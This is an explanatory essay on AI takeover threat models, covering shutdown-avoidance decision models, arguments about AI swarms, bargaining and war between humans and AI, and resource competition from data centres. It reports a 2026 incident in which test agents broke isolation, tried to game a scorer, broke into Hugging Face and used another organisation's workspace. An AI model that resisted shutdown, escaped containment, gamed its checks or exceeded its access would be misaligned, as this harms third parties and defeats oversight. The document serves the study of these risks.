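Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal after people have switched it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when this reason would lead an AI to seize control. In the model, the AI receives a reward r in each period that it runs, and people shut it down for good with probability p per period. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a reward one period away compared with the same reward now. If the AI never resists, it can expect a total of

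r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control at once, it pays a one-off cost C but then runs for ever without any risk of shutdown, which is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains by seizing control unless C exceeds about 49 periods of reward. A short-sighted AI has less to gain, and if γ were below about 0.91, it would cooperate even if C were zero. To represent an AI that shares human values, Saklakov makes C enormous, since such an AI would count harming people as a loss in itself.

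Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, that failure means permanent shutdown, and that C is zero. With the same γ and p, the AI then needs at least a 51% chance of success for a takeover to be worth attempting. If the chance that people shut it down is only 0.1% per period, cooperating is worth about 91r and the AI needs about a 92% chance of success. An AI that expects people to leave it running therefore has much less reason to attempt a takeover.

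Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, people who realise this will try to shut it down first, so peace is unstable. But an AI that wanted to prevent shutdown would not necessarily need to kill anyone, only to take away people's power to switch it off.

### Rivals and raw materials

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would not ignore them. One of his answers is that living things contain energy, which an AI could use if extracting it took less energy than it yielded. The Sun contains far more energy, but the AI could use both. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze.

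Freezing the Earth would kill people through exploitative competition, whereas using their bodies as fuel would be beneficial interference.

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, could build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone might not. Soares expects that killing people would be easier than monitoring them all as they tried to evade it. Killing them would be closer to costly interference, because it would protect the AI's position without directly helping it grow. In the tank, too, costly interference mainly helps an established species keep out newcomers.

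Soares disputes the idea that trade would give an AI a lasting reason to keep people alive. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can use the same materials to make something more useful. He notes that the number of horses fell sharply after people invented cars, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. People would then survive only if the AI cared about them, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

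Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a longer case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, that chapter discusses what motive an AI would have for wiping people out, whether people would still be useful trading partners, and why an AI would not leave them alone when the universe is so big. According to Lawfare's review, they expect training to produce AI systems with strange goals and little use for people. They compare humanity in a war with such an AI to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. This comparison is about who would win, so their case that an AI would attack still depends on its goals.

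### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were only about as capable as humans, because there might be so many of them. He leaves aside why they might attack.

Training an AI system takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy took ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there would still be tens of millions. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each computer.

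In the tank, a few attackers usually do too little harm to displace an established species. This result gives little reassurance about Karnofsky's AIs, which would not start out rare. They would have become numerous by using chips, electricity and money, mostly because people found it profitable to run them. That resource use might not have deprived anyone of necessities by then, but it would have given the AIs the numbers to suppress humans directly.

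One objection is that people could switch off the computers, but Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find some way to run beyond human control. Another is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which might keep one another in check. He replies that this would not help if the AIs cooperated against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in civil wars can also go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

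His conclusion depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. Copies of one system might do so easily, but systems from competing companies could have different goals and might gain more by siding with people.

### War between AI systems

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that an AI would gain very little by killing people for resources. He guessed that doing so might increase the AI's total resources by one part in a trillion to one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which would hardly matter in the long run. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain.

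Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people already spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things they care about only a little. He also argued that a powerful AI could guard against human attack with similarly few resources. Another participant made the same point about Soares's fear of a second superintelligence, writing that even several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

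Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought the likeliest cause would be conflict between powerful AI systems that needed to grow quickly or seize resources from people to win. He considered three other causes:

- A relatively weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, perhaps because it could not otherwise make sure that they were no longer a threat.
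- An AI might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.
- An AI that did not care about people at all might kill them incidentally while gathering resources. Christiano considered this possible but less likely than any of the others.

A hypothetical example shows why war between AIs could make such a difference. Suppose two AIs double their industrial capacity every month. If one pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable, it ends up with half the capacity of the other. In peacetime, it could accept the delay and still get almost everything it wanted, but in a war it could lose everything as a result.

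Conflict between AIs could kill people through both exploitative and interference competition. People could starve because the AIs used farmland and power stations to build weapons, which they would be in less of a hurry to do without the conflict. The AIs might also kill people to stop them from helping an enemy. Other people could die in attacks that one AI aimed at another, which would be interference but not deliberate suppression of humans.

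Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but said it might then replace people with a version it preferred, which he would count as killing them. He also said his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all.

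Another commenter thought competing AIs would probably agree to disempower humans even if they fought each other, as colonial powers often did while conquering other peoples. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that people cannot. If so, AIs might avoid wars with each other but also find it easier to join forces against people. The cause Christiano considered most likely would then be less likely, but people would not necessarily be safer.

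The participants could only guess roughly how many people would die. One first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with harmful goals would kill more than 99% of people, and about a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. The same commenter later lowered the first estimate to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of all people would die. The 2024 forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* still treats the disagreement between Christiano and Soares as unresolved.

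### Why opponents with something to lose might fight

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by dividing it peacefully. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to conflict between humans and AI. He considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

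Suppose the disputed resources are worth 1, the AI has a probability p of winning a war, and the war would destroy a share d of them. If they fight, the AI can expect p(1 − d) and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to only 1 − d, so some division always gives both sides more than war would. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

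The two sides may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. In this example, a deal is possible only if the AI estimates its chances of winning at no more than 25 percentage points higher than humans estimate them. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance and humans think it has a 30% chance, each side expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give them both that much.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially common between humans and AI. It is hard to estimate the chances of winning a war from tests of AI ability, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People also have little insight into how AI systems choose their actions. The two sides might interpret the same evidence differently, and people might be overconfident because they thought of AIs as obedient tools. Uncertainty about AI abilities might also make it easier for either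 side to bluff.

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because one may not trust the other to keep it. Goldstein thinks this problem would be severe if AI systems were becoming more powerful. Suppose there are two sets of resources to divide, one now and one later, each worth 1. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now but would have a 95% chance later. A war now would destroy a fifth of each set, and the winner would take the rest.

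| Choice | Humans now | Humans later | Humans' total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Humans take everything now and bargain again later | 1 | at most 0.24 | at most 1.24 | at least 0.76 |
| Humans take everything now and the AI promises half later | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides would do better if the AI kept its promise than if they went to war now. But when the time came, the AI could expect 0.76 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humans who foresaw this would do better to attack while they were still stronger. The AI might expect the attack and strike first.

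If the AI's chance of winning later were no more than 70%, humans could get at least as much from bargaining as from fighting now. Sudden increases in power are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large increases. More data and computing power tend to make AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear abruptly, and AI systems may help improve their successors.

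Some possible compromises would change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and letting an AI improve itself would leave people weaker later. Conflict over resources can also become conflict over an off switch. In an article by The Debrief, Goldstein says that fighting would become rational for AIs once they controlled enough resources that their chance of success outweighed the advantage people have from their ability to design AIs that can be shut down.

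### Keeping a war limited

Even if fighting began, both sides could benefit from limiting it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. On these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human armies can agree on shared limits, such as not crossing a river, attacking cities or using nuclear weapons, because each side knows that the other could respond in kind. AIs might have no civilians or cities to protect, so people would have less to offer in return for restraint. The AIs' data centres could also be inside human cities, where attacks on them could kill many people.

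Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a clear border to respect. He also suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how quickly they grow, encouraging trade and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. Some of these measures could conflict. For example, a territory where AIs could build factories might make the border clearer but also increase their future power.

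One commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and humanity go to war?* doubted that bargaining would matter much. The commenter argued that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a human opponent, and that ants would gain little by studying how to negotiate with people. Goldstein accepts that his model does not apply to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 1% of the resources, people would get between about 1% and 2% of the resources under the model. That share could be plenty to live on if the total were large enough, but the AI would lose very little by refusing the deal.

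AIs may also lose much less in a war than people would. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflict that harms the AIs from conflict that harms only humans. People would have to make larger concessions to prevent a war in which an AI had little to lose.

### Why compromise might be cheaper

A takeover is risky, and a capable AI might get most of what it wanted legally, by selling its work and becoming rich. People too weak to resist a takeover would also be too weak to pose much of a threat. A wealthy person could easily rob someone on the minimum wage, but would gain very little.

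AIs might also want property laws to protect them from other AIs. An older system could expect newer ones to overtake it, so it might hesitate to set a precedent that the strong can take from the weak. Laws that protected its property could also protect people's savings and pensions.

Critics of this argument reply that AIs might obey the law only until they were strong enough to break it safely. AIs could also agree to respect one another's property while taking people's. Historically, weaker groups have often fared badly against much stronger ones, even when the stronger groups were divided. The case for compromise is therefore more convincing if no coalition of AIs can be confident of winning, or if AIs cannot remove people's legal rights without weakening their own.

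Not every AI would find it easy to become rich lawfully. If competition from other machines pushed an AI's earnings down close to its running costs, the AI would have less to lose by breaking the law.

Some powerful species live alongside weaker ones. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among them even though the wolves could eat their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away. People protect honeybees because the bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people hardly notice most plankton. A more capable AI could eliminate people more easily, but it could also avoid or cooperate with them more easily, so greater ability alone does not show which it would choose.

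These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Species that people wiped out no longer live alongside them, so a survey of present relationships tends to leave out the failures. Bees are also safe partly because people have no cheap substitute for them across most farmland. If an AI could replace everything useful that people did, people would be in the position of Soares's horses. Peaceful relations also do not protect a species from resource drawdown. Even an indifferent AI could be dangerous, just as people who clear a rainforest kill animals they have no wish to harm.

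### An AI that needs human workers

An AI that killed everyone might destroy its own means of survival. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems rely on electricity grids that people operate and repair. Their advanced chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires specialised companies in many countries. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of those companies' engineers. An AI with long-term goals would take a huge risk if it killed these people before it could do their work.

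This argument does not apply to an AI that doesn't care about its own future. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, although it might still kill people and destroy itself in the process. An AI that needed workers could also, in principle, keep those people under its control and kill others, though AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to secure the cooperation of so many people in so many places.

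A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it does not consider how an AI would try to solve them. For example, the lifetime of a chip does not by itself show how long an AI could survive, because a smaller number of AIs could run on fewer chips. But a smaller group would be weaker against any human survivors, and reducing the number of AIs would not repair the power grid.

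Capable robots would reduce an AI's dependence on people but not end it immediately. AI Impacts notes that most people have hands capable of making a chip but lack the skills. An AI would need to practise every stage of production before it could be confident of managing without people. AI Impacts expects people to notice this practice more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its goals.

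However, people might not stop it even if they noticed. If robots were cheaper than human workers, companies would have good reason to train them to repair power lines and make chips. An AI would not have to practise in secret, because people would pay for its training. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots have already taken over much of the economy before they kill the people who rebel. By competing for work and income, machines could remove one of the main practical obstacles to direct suppression.

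If robots ran the power stations and chip factories, some of the AIs' motives for suppressing people could also weaken, because people would find it harder to switch AIs off or build a rival. Killing people would no longer threaten the AIs' survival, but it would also do less to protect them. Lo and Zhao's result that AI cannot drive humans extinct would no longer apply, because it covers only AI that cannot restore itself.

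The risk of deliberate killing could be greatest during the transition, when robots could keep the infrastructure running but people could still threaten the AIs. A short transition would give people less time to react, while a long one would give the two sides more time to reach a settlement, but also more time for a conflict to begin. If people survived the transition, they would pose less of a threat to the AIs, but the AIs could still take the land and energy people needed.

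## What present AI systems show about each mechanism

People already share electricity, power equipment and memory chips with AI systems, so researchers can measure how much AI leaves for other uses. There is less evidence on direct harm, and most of it comes from one incident in July 2026.

### Electricity worldwide

Data centres house the computers that run AI and most other online services. They used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that they used 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) puts the world's consumption that year at about 28,600 TWh, which makes the data centres' share about 1.7%, although the IEA also gives 1.5% for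 2025. These totals include data centres that do no AI work. Data centres built mainly for AI increased their electricity use by 50% in 2025.

Data centres have not yet reduced the electricity available to other users worldwide. Their use rose by 70 TWh, while total world use rose by 3%, or about 830 TWh, so all other users together used roughly 760 TWh more than the year before.

Data centres could reduce the amount of electricity left for everyone else if their use kept growing much faster than total supply. If their use grew by 17% a year and total supply by 3%, that amount would start to shrink in about 2044, when data centres would begin to take the whole of each year's increase. If their use grew by 30% a year, this would happen in about 2033. The IEA expects growth of only about 14% a year until 2030, when data centres would use 950 TWh, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Power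 companies can also build faster when demand rises. Infobae reports that the IEA's director expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW over the last ten, partly to power electric cars and air conditioning.

Greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people have begun to use AI for video, reasoning and long multi-step jobs, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Firms in Korinek's model likewise add machines as the cost of running one falls.

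### Power prices in one grid region

Electricity is hard to move between continents, so a region can run short even when there is plenty worldwide. PJM Interconnection manages the grid and wholesale power markets across 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) gives the average wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour (MWh) there in the first half of each year.

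| Part of the cost | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 |
| Total, including small items | $76.16 | $114.50 |

Suppliers pay power stations for capacity, which means being available when demand peaks. Monitoring Analytics, the region's independent market monitor, calculates that counting data centres in the capacity market added $11.11 per MWh to the 2026 total. A household that used 10 MWh a year would pay about $111 more if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

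That $11.11 is about 29% of the rise in the total. Fuel and related supplies caused about a third of the rise in energy prices, and penalties for overloaded power lines caused almost half. The $11.11 covers only data centres' effect on capacity costs. Data centres may also have contributed to the overloading, so the figure may underestimate what they added to the wholesale price.

Supply has not caught up with demand, although higher prices should encourage companies to build power stations. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the price reached its legal ceiling in the July 2026 capacity auction and the reserve shortfall grew. The ceiling protects households from even higher prices but also limits what a new power station can earn. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions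 (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

Some of this harm begins before the data centres exist, because the auctions buy capacity for future years based on forecast demand. A planned data centre can therefore raise a household's bill, whereas a bacterium must be present to use up a nutrient. If nobody builds the data centre, the household has paid for capacity that the region did not need.

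Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, recommends leaving forecast data-centre demand out of the capacity market and requiring data centres to provide their own new power stations. Data centres and other customers would then draw less on the same supply. In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars.

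The price rise is exploitative competition, since enough new power stations and lines would bring prices back down. It is also avoidable. The IEA points out that where a region has spare power stations, steady extra demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more customers. In that case, data centres would leave other users better off.

### Memory chips and power equipment

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data very quickly. The IEA describes a shortage that developed within about six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A shortage that long tends to raise prices. It can also affect people who never use AI, if manufacturers make less of the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops so they can make more of the kind that AI companies pay more for.

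Chip production has grown, but demand has grown faster. The number of AI servers in use has risen eighteenfold since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which summarises the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The IEA expects shortages of memory, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to continue for several years. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) describes rising prices and longer waits for transformers and gas turbines, which hospitals, factories and towns also need.

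These shortages also slow AI down. A data centre cannot run without memory or a transformer, and the IEA has moderated its forecast of data centres' electricity use for this reason. But unlike the tank's fixed inflow, the supply of these parts can grow, because manufacturers can build more factories.

A more expensive laptop is also a much smaller harm than a food shortage. The memory shortage fits Korinek and Stiglitz's first stage of competition, which is over materials such as silicon. PJM's prices may be an early, local sign of the second stage, which is over land and energy.

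### Competition between people

In all these markets, the buyers are companies that people own. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. No AI system was bidding for power or chips for itself. A household that pays more for electricity is losing out to the owners and customers of these companies, and may be one of those customers.

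People have a control over AI's growth that the losing species in the tank does not have, because AI companies can no longer pay for all their data centres themselves and depend on lenders and investors. If those investors came to expect poor returns, construction would slow even if electricity were plentiful.

However, human ownership does not protect people who own nothing, such as the 20 without land in the illustration of Korinek's model. The present figures show that one group's use of AI can raise another group's costs, but they can't show whether owners would keep control of much more capable systems or whether governments would compensate the people made worse off.

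### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

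OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had a task with no solution, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have joined mainly to get information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found more than one motive for most of them. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or earlier attempts at the tasks, and 66 in shared computing infrastructure or passwords. It listed helping other agents as a motive for 21. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

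The agents attacked an outside company for information they did not need. They already had answers that would have passed. They expected the scorer to reject these answers because of how they had worked them out, but OpenAI was not running that check.

The break-in harmed Hugging Face directly, and more electricity or chips would not have undone the harm. But Hugging Face was not competing with the agents, and getting into its servers did not help them multiply at anyone's expense. The case is a little like that of the birds that chase a harmless species because they mistake it for a rival. The agents also took over a workspace that another organisation had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier internet access. This was closer to beneficial interference because they gained the use of someone else's computer, though they still used it for the test.

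The incident is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes harm third parties to complete a task. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

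It is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to suppress people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from humans, and the investigators found no sign that the agents saw people as rivals for resources. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own run, so that others could learn from the result, which is contrary to what the argument about the off switch would suggest. Several of these agents believed that they had already failed their task, so they had little left to lose.

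The agents' cooperation is relevant to Karnofsky's argument, which depends on large numbers of AIs working together. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the work to others while sharing the benefits, although this would have been easy. But these agents came from one company, ran on a few similar models and mostly faced the same problem, so they are weak evidence of how systems from competing companies would behave.

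Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved. The agreed scope of their inquiry also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR says a full inquiry would need to reproduce the behaviour, search the training data for similar cases and, ideally, test what happens when developers remove parts of that data. Until someone does this, it is hard to say whether better-designed tests would prevent such attacks or whether the agents would behave similarly elsewhere.

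### Restrictions that people place on AI

At present, people block AI systems much more often than AI systems block people. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026, and AI laboratories have paused some of their own training. Communities have opposed nearby data centres, and governments have restricted trade in their components. The IEA notes that combatants have attacked data centres in conflict zones, although they were presumably targeting other people rather than AI systems.

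Some of these restrictions are responses to scarcity. According to Asianet Newsable, planned data centres in Texas would need far more power than the state's grid can now supply at its peak. A pause that ends once there are enough power lines stems from a shared shortage, whereas refusing connections when there was power to spare would be interference alone. A laboratory's pause for safety reasons is interference in this sense, because more electricity would not end it. This interference also slows the laboratory's own progress.

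Interference that burdens its user suits an established population, as in the tank. People are roughly in that position because they own the power stations and chip factories and can switch the computers off, but their control is imperfect. Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had found agents misusing one of its internal systems. The company paused some tests, erased the messages the agents had left for one another and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents in the new tests were communicating again within a day. Hugging Face shut out the last intruders on 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

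Companies can also get around restrictions on data centres. Where they cannot connect to the grid soon, some plan to generate their own electricity. By August 2026, they had planned about 180 GW of gas-fired power for data centres in the United States, according to Portfolio. Most of it may never run, or may start late, because turbines are scarce. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of gas power at data centres will be in use worldwide by 2030. For now, the people trying to get around the restrictions are mostly the owners of AI systems, so these disputes provide little evidence about how well people could restrict AI systems that built and ran their own power stations.
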